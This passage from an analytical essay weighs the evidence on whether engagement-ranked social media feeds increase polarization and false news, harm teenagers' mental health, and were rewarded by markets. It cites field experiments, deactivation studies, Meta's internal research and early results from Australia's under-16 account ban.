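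Switching feeds had no effect on affective polarization. The study is good evidence that a ranked feed can change what people think about policy and the news, but not that it makes the two sides hate each other, which is the more common charge. It is also unclear how much of the shift came from predicted engagement. X's code in 2023 boosted paying subscribers' posts, which would have added to the shift if those subscribers leaned right. But Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the algorithm already favored right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Whether a shift to the right is a harm depends on one's politics, but people in either party might object to a ranking formula that changes opinions about a war.

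*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on hostility. The researchers kept X's ranked feed and changed only the position of hostile political posts. When participants opened X, a browser extension intercepted the feed, and a large language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about 11 percent of what participants normally saw.

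The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users, whose feeds were left unchanged for the first three days. For some participants, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed, so they saw 91 percent fewer. They ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group. For others, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, and they ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to three years or more of the long-term rise in partisan animosity in the United States. The estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the changes lasted.

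Piccardi's result shows that hostile posts affect polarization, but not how many of them engagement ranking adds to a feed. In an exploratory analysis, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts as a whole got more than other posts. This suggests that ranking by predicted engagement could increase hostility mainly by showing people more political posts.

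Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, they used a browser extension to alter people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. They assigned 9,386 participants to either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives. On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own side and toward the other side by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly toward their own side. Two alternatives had statistically significant individual effects of about 0.04 SD each. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from credible outlets with a range of political leanings. The researchers found no change in support for partisan violence, and participants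 reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

These effects are small, though a platform could apply a new ranking to everyone indefinitely. They also don't show that existing feeds caused hostility, because a better feed could reduce hostility that has other causes.

A blunter approach is to pay people to stay off the platform. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. Deactivation reduced how much people knew about the news. It also reduced political polarization, mainly in views on policy issues, while the effect on affective polarization was not statistically significant. Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and coauthors (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, ran a larger experiment with six weeks of deactivation before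 the 2020 vote and found effects close to zero on both kinds of polarization. Neither experiment isolates the effect of ranking, because people who deactivate also lose their friends' posts, their groups and the ads. Still, if six weeks off Facebook barely affects how people feel about the other party, it would be surprising if a few weeks of a different ranking had a large effect.

### How much false news people see

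*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced how stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The false stories spread farther and faster. The paper attributed the difference to people, since bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate.

The study didn't test a ranking algorithm, though people often cite it as evidence against them. Twitter's timeline was mostly chronological until 2016, so for most of the period false stories spread faster than true ones without a ranked feed. The results still point to a risk, because if people are more likely to share false stories, a formula that rewards predicted sharing will move those stories up unless something else in the formula moves them down. The study also provides little information about how much false news a typical person sees, because it covered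 only stories that fact-checkers had looked at.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on this. It covers what all active American adults on the two platforms saw in 2020 from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. These sources supplied 1.1 percent of the content the median Facebook user saw and 0.1 percent of what the median Instagram user saw, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. But 23 percent of Facebook users, or about 53 million accounts, received nearly 80 percent of the content from these sources. The most exposed 2.5 percent, which would be close to 6 million accounts, got around 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups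 from such sources.

The researchers also ran an experiment with nearly 16,000 volunteers. For three months around the election, they removed posts by these sources from half of the volunteers' feeds, which reduced exposure by about 70 percent. The change had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, polarization or trust in the media, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content. Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author, argues in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter such content already hold strong views and may seek out material that supports them. If she is right, the concentration mostly reflects what people want to see. But it could also reflect years of group and page recommendations, and an experiment that begins in 2020 can't separate the two.

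Rizoiu calls the study good science but doubts that it settles the debate. The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, at a time when Meta's emergency measures were already reducing untrustworthy content for everyone. More seriously, a source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice, and in January 2020 they published only about 300 fact-checks in the United States. The low exposure figures therefore cover only sources that fact-checkers had caught twice.

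A lot of misleading content falls outside that definition. *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a summary of research by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, covers stories that cast doubt on vaccines but that fact-checkers never flagged. UTS reports that these stories had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the flagged misinformation. In an exploratory analysis, Allen's team estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen vaccine-skeptical content. That estimate includes the effect of all such content, whether people saw it because of Facebook's ranking or because their friends posted it.

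Exposure to falsehoods may also have changed since 2020. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the company can therefore no longer carry out the intervention they tested, and that exposure could increase considerably.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

As Narayanan pointed out, user experiments can't measure harm that reaches both the treatment and control groups. Suppose a senator notices that insults get more attention than policy proposals and starts posting insults, which makes everyone who follows the senator 5 degrees colder toward the other party. People in the control group and people with a chronological feed both see the insults, so the measured effect is zero.

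Participants' friends cause a similar problem. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, and those friends may have been passing on what the algorithm had shown them. Platforms' long-running chronological holdouts don't solve this because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, they measure effects only on viewers. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) generalizes the objection, arguing that randomized trials suit outcomes that each person experiences independently, but are a poor way to establish the causes of outcomes that emerge from people interacting, such as a society's polarization.

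There is some reason to think the missing effects are real. People who post for a living study X's ranking weights and adapt to them, and politicians have at least as much reason to do so. Stray and colleagues expect that adopting one of their rankings for everyone on a platform would reduce polarization more than they measured, because creators would respond to the new incentives and less polarized users share less polarizing content. The researchers also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

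But this objection can't establish harm by itself. It explains how a large harm could go undetected in the experiments, but a large benefit could go undetected for the same reason. Showing that ranking has changed how politicians behave requires other evidence, such as a comparison of what they post before and after a platform changes its formula. A platform could also change the feeds of whole regions or clusters of friends and compare those groups with others.

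### National trends and the premise of harm

Stray and colleagues report that the gap between how Americans feel about their own party and about the other one has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, roughly halfway through that period, so ranked feeds can't have started the trend. They could have kept it going after other causes weakened, but the measured effects are small. Stray's alternative rankings narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees, compared with growth of about 24 degrees over the four decades. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that social media is a primary cause of polarization as one of three common misperceptions. The experiments can't prove the paper right, given what they miss, but nobody has produced comparably strong evidence against it.

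For politics, premise 2 of the argument from precedent holds only in a modest form, and better for X than for Facebook or Instagram. X's ranking has shown people more hostile political posts than a chronological feed would, including many they said they didn't want. Hostile posts make people somewhat colder toward the other side, at least for a few days, and starting to use X's ranked feed changed some people's opinions. Russell's claim that feed algorithms contributed to a resurgence of fascism goes far beyond this evidence. The weak reading of the precedent needs only some harm on some platforms, and the evidence from X gives it a little support. Arguing that markets rewarded a political disaster would require showing effects on politicians, publishers and networks much larger than those researchers have so far measured in individual users.

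## Do social media feeds harm teenagers' mental health?

Harm to a teenager's own mood or sleep should be easier to detect than harm to a country's politics, because it falls largely on the person using the app. Researchers have looked for this harm for more than a decade and still disagree about its size. They mostly agree that young people's mental health has worsened, and disagree mainly about the cause. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) cites a national survey in which the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 reporting a major depressive episode in the past year grew by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018.

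### The dispute

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of worsening mental health among teenagers. His case relies partly on timing. Depression and self-harm began rising among teenagers in several English-speaking countries in the early 2010s, as teenagers moved their social lives onto phones, and they rose most among girls. Haidt also thinks the harm is partly collective, since a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay.

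Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in a review of the book that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects of the size Haidt suggests and found small or mixed associations, or none. She added that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if the apps were harmless. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this figure combined boys with girls and social media with television, and that the correlation is much stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

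The answer also depends on what researchers measure. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier reviews as showing that social media use has a weak negative relationship with self-esteem, almost none with well-being, and a moderately positive one with closeness to friends. The research institute Children and Screens concluded in *Social Media Youth Mental Health Research at a Glance* (June 2026) that social media contributes to poor mental health, especially among heavy users, but is not the sole cause, and that some uses are beneficial.

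Neither correlations nor timing can settle the dispute. A post on a statistics blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), criticizes the many charts that mark a technology's arrival with a vertical line through a national trend. A lot else changed in the same years. The post singles out the study by Braghieri and colleagues as one of the few whose design could reveal cause and effect.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

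Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues collected the dates on which it reached 775 colleges and matched them to seventeen rounds of a national survey of students' health. They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that over a year, the share of students with depression rises from 25 to 28 percent at a college that just got Facebook, and from 25 to 26 percent at one that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect of Facebook is the extra 2 percentage points.

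The actual result was about that large. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD, equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every 100. Braghieri and colleagues put this at around 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. The students they predicted to be most vulnerable, based on characteristics such as age and gender, also reported more depression diagnoses, psychotherapy and antidepressant use.

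The method assumes that colleges would have followed the same trend without Facebook. That may be wrong, because the colleges that got Facebook early differed from those that got it late. The researchers found that the result held when they allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend. They also compared students at the same college with different lengths of access, and the effect grew with exposure.

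Braghieri and colleagues calculate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook accounts for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. If so, Haidt would be right that social media is an important cause, though other causes would explain about three quarters of the rise. But the calculation applies an effect measured in 2004–2006 to later years, when both Facebook and its users had changed a lot.

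The effect most likely arose because students compared themselves unfavorably with other students. It was larger for those who might have felt left out because they lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. The study found no significant evidence that students were worse off because the internet disrupted their lives.

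This study is strong evidence that a social network can harm young people, but it is not evidence about engagement-based ranking. The students browsed one another's profiles before the News Feed existed, so no algorithm chose posts for them. They were also in college, so the study doesn't show how a 13-year-old would react.

### Paying people to leave

The 2020 deactivation experiment that found almost no effect on polarization also measured how people felt. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. The researchers offered some participants $150 to stay off one platform for the six weeks before the election, and the control group $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed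 or anxious over the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations (SD), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD.

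Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 SD, while leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger adults. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and when researchers examine many subgroups, some will show large effects by chance. The result for young women is more credible than most such findings because critics had already singled out this group. It still needs a replication, and it doesn't cover girls under 18.

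The experiment may understate the harm. People who left Instagram shifted all of the time they saved to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The experiment measured how much worse Instagram is than whatever replaced it, so if the replacements cause similar harm, most of the damage would not show up in the results. Participants also quit Instagram while their friends stayed on it, whereas Facebook reached whole colleges at once. If Haidt is right that the harm is partly collective, studies of individuals will miss some of it.

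Other features of the design could have exaggerated the harm. Participants knew they had quit, and some probably expected to feel better. Having the control group quit for a week reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the study. The weeks before a tense election may also have been an unusually good time to be offline, though the effect of quitting was not significantly larger for people who were more engaged in politics.

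Allcott and colleagues also used their data to test the methods behind most earlier research. The usual correlational approaches gave results that differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions. This is a problem for both sides, because a correlation could be weak despite real harm or strong when there is none.

### Meta's own research

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published findings from internal research that a former employee had taken from Facebook (now Meta). According to a company presentation from March 2020, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

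Facebook replied that some of the research had involved only about 40 teenagers, and that the research was not designed to establish causes. The company also pointed to a survey covering twelve problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For every problem except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse.

Facebook was right about the limits of this research, but they apply equally to the reassuring answers. A girl who says Instagram eases her loneliness doesn't know how lonely she would be if she and her friends had never used it. The surveys are still good evidence of what many girls believed, and they pointed to unfavorable comparison with others, the kind of harm that Braghieri and colleagues had found among college students.

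In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filings, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts accused Meta of burying causal evidence of harm. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, and that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would feel better after leaving it.

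The objection is reasonable, since people who quit Facebook know they have quit. But the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which Meta helped run and which had a better control group, found an effect in the same direction. This makes Project Mercury's result plausible, although neither study shows what would happen to younger teenagers.

### How a small average can hide a harmed minority

Even a good estimate of the average effect can mislead if social media affects people very differently. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 63 Dutch teenagers aged 14 and 15 six times a day for a week. On average, the teenagers felt neither better nor worse when they had just used social media. But individually, 46 percent tended to feel better after browsing, 44 percent felt about the same, and 10 percent felt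 worse.

The table applies these percentages to an invented school with 100 students, and assumes that happiness runs from 0 to 100.

| Number of students | Effect on each student's happiness | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | +2 | +92 |
| 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −9 | −90 |
| All 100 | +0.02 on average | +2 |

A researcher who compared average happiness with and without social media would find a difference of 0.02 points and report no effect, even though social media made ten students much less happy. If the school could stop all its students from using social media, it would help those ten a lot and make 46 others slightly less happy.

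The same arithmetic applies to the deactivation experiment. If leaving Facebook helped only one user in ten, the average gain of 0.060 SD would mean a gain of 0.6 SD for those it helped, more than twice the average effect of the psychological treatments. Allcott and colleagues did not find significantly larger gains among heavy users or among people who were unhappier at the start. But they only compared the top and bottom halves of users, which is a crude way to look for an effect concentrated in one user in ten.

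Nobody knows what share of teenagers social media harms. The 10 percent in the study of 63 teenagers was only six people. A later three-week study by the same group found negative effects for 28 percent and positive effects for 26 percent. In the largest of these studies, van der Wal and colleagues had 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 keep a diary for 100 days in 2023. Every evening, participants looked up how long they had used their three main platforms and rated how happy they felt, how satisfied they were with themselves, and how close they felt to their friends. For 60 percent, social media had negative effects on at least two of the three ratings and a positive effect on none. For another 13.6 percent, it had both positive and negative effects.

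The harmed group in that study is a majority, possibly because social media had changed. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that many earlier studies predate the shift toward platforms like TikTok, which show an endless stream of algorithmically chosen posts. But a diary can't fully separate cause from effect. A teenager who stays home after a fight with a friend will probably scroll more, feel unhappy and feel less close to friends, even if the scrolling caused neither feeling. Repeating the questions for 100 days gives a more precise estimate of the association but doesn't show what causes what.

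It is also unclear whether the same teenagers are harmed all the time. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) studied 297 teenagers for two three-week periods, six months apart. The correlation between a teenager's apparent response to social media in the first period and in the second was only 0.05 to 0.25, where 1 would mean that the teenagers ranked in the same order both times. The first Covid lockdown fell between the two periods, and noise in the estimates for individuals lowers the correlation. Still, if vulnerability comes and goes with a breakup or a bad term at school, platforms can't protect teenagers just by identifying a fixed group of vulnerable users. More teenagers would also be harmed at some point than in any one month.

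People who doubt that social media is harmful in general often accept that it seriously harms a few. Mike Masnick's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (Techdirt, 2026), written after that year's verdicts against Meta and YouTube, cites the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite significant impairment, but the wrong one for the vast majority. Masnick concludes that blanket bans and sweeping lawsuits are the wrong remedy. But if 2 percent of 20 million teenage users were seriously affected, that would still be 400,000 teenagers.

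### Australia's age limit

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The requirement could eventually provide the evidence that the other studies lack, because it covers young teenagers and applies to whole groups of friends at once.

So far, the law has removed too few children from social media to provide a real test. The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), compares surveys of 803 children aged 10 to 15 taken just before the law took effect and about three months later. The share with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress and well-being did not change. Half of the children who still had accounts said this was because the platform had not yet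 asked them to confirm their age.

Some children also kept using the platforms without an account. The share who used social media at all fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). If 4.4 percent of children quit and their well-being improved by an average of 0.111 SD, the gain that Allcott and colleagues found for young women, the national average would improve by about 0.005 SD, which a survey of 803 children could not detect. The unchanged well-being results are therefore not evidence that social media is harmless.

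*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. It found no clear difference in use at the age limit, and more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. These changes could reflect a modest effect of the law. The researchers planned the sample to detect a fall from 90 to 45 percent, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

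Later data look similar. In July 2026, 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 told researchers that they had kept or created an account since the law took effect (Xinhua, *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban*, 2026).

The official surveys give Haidt's argument about collective harm a little support. The share of children who thought that kids without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. If fewer children believe this, each child may lose less by quitting. The eSafety Commissioner cautions that the change may reflect public discussion of the law, since so few children had lost their accounts.

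### Ranking, other features and lost sleep

Even a perfectly enforced ban would not show which part of social media causes harm, because it removes everything at once. Like counts give teenagers a public score to compare with their friends'. Notifications interrupt homework and can wake people up. Endless scrolling removes the stopping point at the bottom of a page. Ranking determines which bodies, parties and arguments a teenager sees. Any of these could do harm without the others, and a platform could fix one and leave the rest in place.

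Scrolling late at night can also deprive teenagers of sleep, even if every post is pleasant. A video game or a television series could do the same. *The Impact of Social Media on Adolescents' Eating and Sleeping Habits*, a review from November 2025, describes studies that link TikTok to putting off bedtime, and nighttime use of YouTube to worse sleep. It concludes that what teenagers see affects their health more than which platform they use. If so, ranking would play an important role because it determines much of what they see, though their choices about whom to follow also matter.

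The few comparisons that come closer to isolating the effect of ranking have mixed results. In the 100-day diary study, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. This would fit with ranked feeds from strangers being worse than messages from friends, but van der Wal and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory, and the platforms differ in many other ways. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranking intensified both good and bad feelings. In another study, Facebook's 2018 formula made no detectable difference to general well-being. Neither study focused on teenagers.

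Premise 2 of the argument from precedent may not require that ranking itself caused the harm. Platforms also use engagement to judge notifications and other features in A/B tests. If a company keeps endless scrolling because it increases time spent, and endless scrolling keeps teenagers awake, then optimizing for engagement has harmed them even if the order of the posts did not. The comparisons that hurt college students in 2004 are harder to blame on optimization, since they seem to have come from letting people see one another's social lives. The evidence that social media harms some young people is therefore stronger than the evidence that engagement-based ranking does.

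A direct test would randomly assign consenting teenagers to a chronological feed, hidden like counts or no notifications at night, and track their sleep and mood for several months. Outside researchers would struggle to run it, because browser extensions can't change the apps on teenagers' phones. Platforms could run it easily, since they already run similar experiments to measure engagement.

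## Did markets reward the harm, and why did correction take so long?

Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that markets rewarded the harm, or at least failed to correct it. This could mean three different things. Markets may have rewarded engagement, so platforms earned more when people used them more. They may have rewarded the harm itself, so a platform earned more with a harmful feature than without it. Or they may have failed to punish harm, so a platform lost nothing by keeping a harmful feature.

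Suppose a platform's late-night notifications keep teenagers awake. If the notifications also raise advertising revenue by 1 percent, the market is rewarding the harm itself, and the company has to give up money to stop. If they don't affect revenue, the market is only failing to punish the harm, and the company can stop without losing revenue once somebody points out the problem.

### Users and revenue

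Markets rewarded engagement. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, makes almost all its money from advertising, and people who spend longer in its apps see more ads.

| Year | Revenue | Daily users in December |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $5.1 billion | 0.62 billion (Facebook only) |
| 2017 | $40.7 billion | 1.40 billion (Facebook only) |
| 2024 | $164.5 billion | 3.35 billion (all Meta's apps) |
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | 3.58 billion (all Meta's apps) |

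The later user counts include Instagram and WhatsApp, so the table exaggerates the growth in users. But revenue grew almost fivefold between 2017 (Netimperative) and 2025 (Meta, 2026). During those years Meta went through the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, the leak of its research on teenage girls and lawsuits from dozens of states. Revenue fell only in 2022, by about 1 percent, after Apple made it harder to track iPhone users and while TikTok was drawing people away.

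This growth doesn't show that harm increased revenue. In 2025, Meta showed 12 percent more ads than the year before and charged 9 percent more for each, which together account for the 22 percent rise in revenue. Some of the extra ads went to new users, and better targeting can raise prices without any change to the feed, because advertisers will pay more for an ad that sells more. There is no identical company with a gentler feed to compare Meta with, which would show what harm contributed, but platforms have run experiments that compare more and less harmful versions of a product.

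### When a healthier feed looked expensive

On January 11, 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favor posts from friends and family and warned that people might spend less time on the site at first. Facebook's shares fell 4 percent the next day, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook Could Lose Up to $23 Billion in Market Cap Today* (2018). An analyst at the investment bank Stifel stopped recommending the stock, citing "too much uncertainty" about the change's economic effect, according to Interaksyon's *Facebook changes News Feed* (2018).

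Three weeks later, Facebook (2018) disclosed that earlier changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about 5 percent of the total, or two minutes per daily user. The shares fell again in after-hours trading. But revenue had beaten forecasts, and the company said the average ad was bringing in much more. One analyst, quoted in Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*, summed up the news as "better quality engagement and better ability to target ads". The shares ended the next day at about $193, up from about $188 before the first announcement.

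Investors seem to have treated time spent as a sign of future revenue and stopped worrying when revenue held up. They reacted more harshly that July, when Facebook's shares fell 19 percent in a day after the company forecast slower growth and lower profit margins. The lower margins were partly due to more spending on safety and security, but a forecast of slower growth would have hurt the shares anyway.

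A test that Facebook ran in 2020 provides more direct evidence. The company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to an internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the most widely seen posts, especially those in the top 1 or 2 percent, were more likely than average to be bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in a November 2020 New York Times article, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, that engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team wrote internally that the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". It then tried a weaker demotion, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or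 time spent, and Facebook adopted it.

Facebook's leaders reasoned similarly about reshared posts. In 2020, staff proposed that the feed stop favoring posts that its software predicted people would reshare in long chains, because these were more often false or divisive. The company made this change for political and health posts. But an internal memo that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021 recorded Zuckerberg's condition for going further: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", was the company's main measure of engagement.

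These decisions are good evidence that managers believed a less harmful feed would hurt the business. It's less clear that they were right. The New York Times did not report how much sessions fell, and because Facebook adopted the weaker demotion, nobody found out whether the fall would have lasted.

Investors didn't force these choices on the company either. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, which let him announce a change in 2018 that he expected to reduce usage. He will probably keep that control, since Meta now plans to raise cash with a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Facebook's record therefore reflects its founder's priorities as well as market pressure.

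### When a healthier feed paid off later

In two other experiments, the healthier version looked worse at first and better later. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook applied fewer of its quality measures to the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. The measures that mattered most targeted clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertising. After one month, this group was more active than other users on most counts and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, it was less active overall.

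YouTube had a similar experience when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was 0.5 percent lower three weeks later, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that kept the old ranking.

If revenue rose in proportion to posts seen, a 0.4 percent increase in posts seen would have been worth about $800 million to Meta in 2025. An engineer who saw only the first month of Facebook's experiment would have had a strong argument for removing the quality measures.

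The reversal probably happens because people take time to change their habits. In a hypothetical example, clickbait makes every visit 2 percent longer from the first day, but it disappoints people, so they visit 0.2 percent less often each month. After one month, total time is up 1.8 percent. After ten months the gain has disappeared, and after two years total time is down almost 3 percent.

In this example, a team could add clickbait, pass a two-week launch test, meet its annual goal and still leave the company with less usage in the second year. The company would be misjudging its own interests, and the market would not be rewarding the harm. A competitor that ran longer tests could do less harm and earn more. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe generally believed that many kinds of quality measures increase long-term retention.

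This is the best evidence against premise 3, but it applies mainly to harms that disappoint users. Someone who clicks on a sensational headline and lands on an ad farm has a reason to open the app less often. But someone who reads a false story about a vaccine, believes it and sends it to friends has had a satisfying visit. A retention test of any length would miss the harm to those friends. The "bad for the world" posts may have been more like the vaccine story, in which case Facebook would not have regained the lost sessions by waiting.

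### Why users didn't leave

Even users who regret the time they spend on an app may not leave it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) examines one reason, habit. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed software on their Android phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid some of them to use these apps less, and their use fell by 39 percent, or 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, their use stayed 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. The lasting drop suggests that use is partly a habit, which people can weaken by using the apps less for a while.

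Other participants received no payment for cutting back but could set daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so they couldn't lift it whenever they wanted to keep scrolling. These participants used the apps 16 percent less over twelve weeks. People who already spent as much time on an app as they thought best would have no reason to set a limit they couldn't immediately lift. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of the time people spent on the apps.

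This is the strongest evidence that markets rewarded harm itself, at least if time that people wish they had spent differently counts as a harm. If the same 31 percent applied to Meta's apps, and revenue were proportional to time, Meta would have earned around $62 billion in 2025 from use that its users would have prevented if they could. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the study covered a different mix of apps during a pandemic, and advertisers may pay less to reach people scrolling half-asleep late at night.

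A platform that sells advertising loses money when limits on use work, so it has little incentive to meet users' demand for them. Phone makers have less to lose and do offer screen-time limits, but users can often dismiss these with a tap. The participants in the experiment were also partly unaware of their self-control problems, and people who don't expect to overuse an app won't look for one that restrains them.

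Users may also stay because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. Then they asked how much each student would need to be paid, or would pay, to have both their own account and those of the other participating students at their university deactivated. The researchers told students that their answers could determine real payments and deactivations, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

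| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone for four weeks | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, including themselves | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would be better off if the platform didn't exist | 64% | 48% |

The second row shows that many students use TikTok because being the only one without it would be worse than having it. The $59 a month in the first row therefore does not by itself measure what TikTok was worth to the average user. Fear of missing out was a common reason for staying among students who would have preferred a world without the platform. Students without accounts were also willing to pay for others to quit, so the platforms make people who never signed up worse off.

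These results challenge the inference that people like a product because they keep using it. They also weaken the evidence from Meta's monopoly case that users prefer today's apps, because individual behavior can't show what people would choose together. But the students were predicting how much they would enjoy a month without TikTok, and they may have been wrong. Generalizing from college students would also be a mistake, because their social lives overlap much more than those of most adults.

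### Competitors and advertisers

Critics often blame the lack of correction on Meta's dominance. This partly explains it for an app built around friends, because users who dislike Facebook's feed can't take their friends to a competitor, which gives Facebook less reason to improve it. Dominance explains less for an app that mainly shows videos by strangers, since someone can move from Instagram to TikTok in a minute and find plenty to watch. Such switching was a large part of why the government lost its monopoly case against Meta.

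Competition can make correction harder. If Instagram stops sending notifications at night and TikTok doesn't, some of Instagram's users will spend their evenings on TikTok. Meta made this argument in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), a statement about its 2026 settlement with American states, writing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but people who left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment did shift their time to other apps. More competitors would help with harms that users notice and dislike, but would do little about harm to other people, because an app can't attract users by reducing it.

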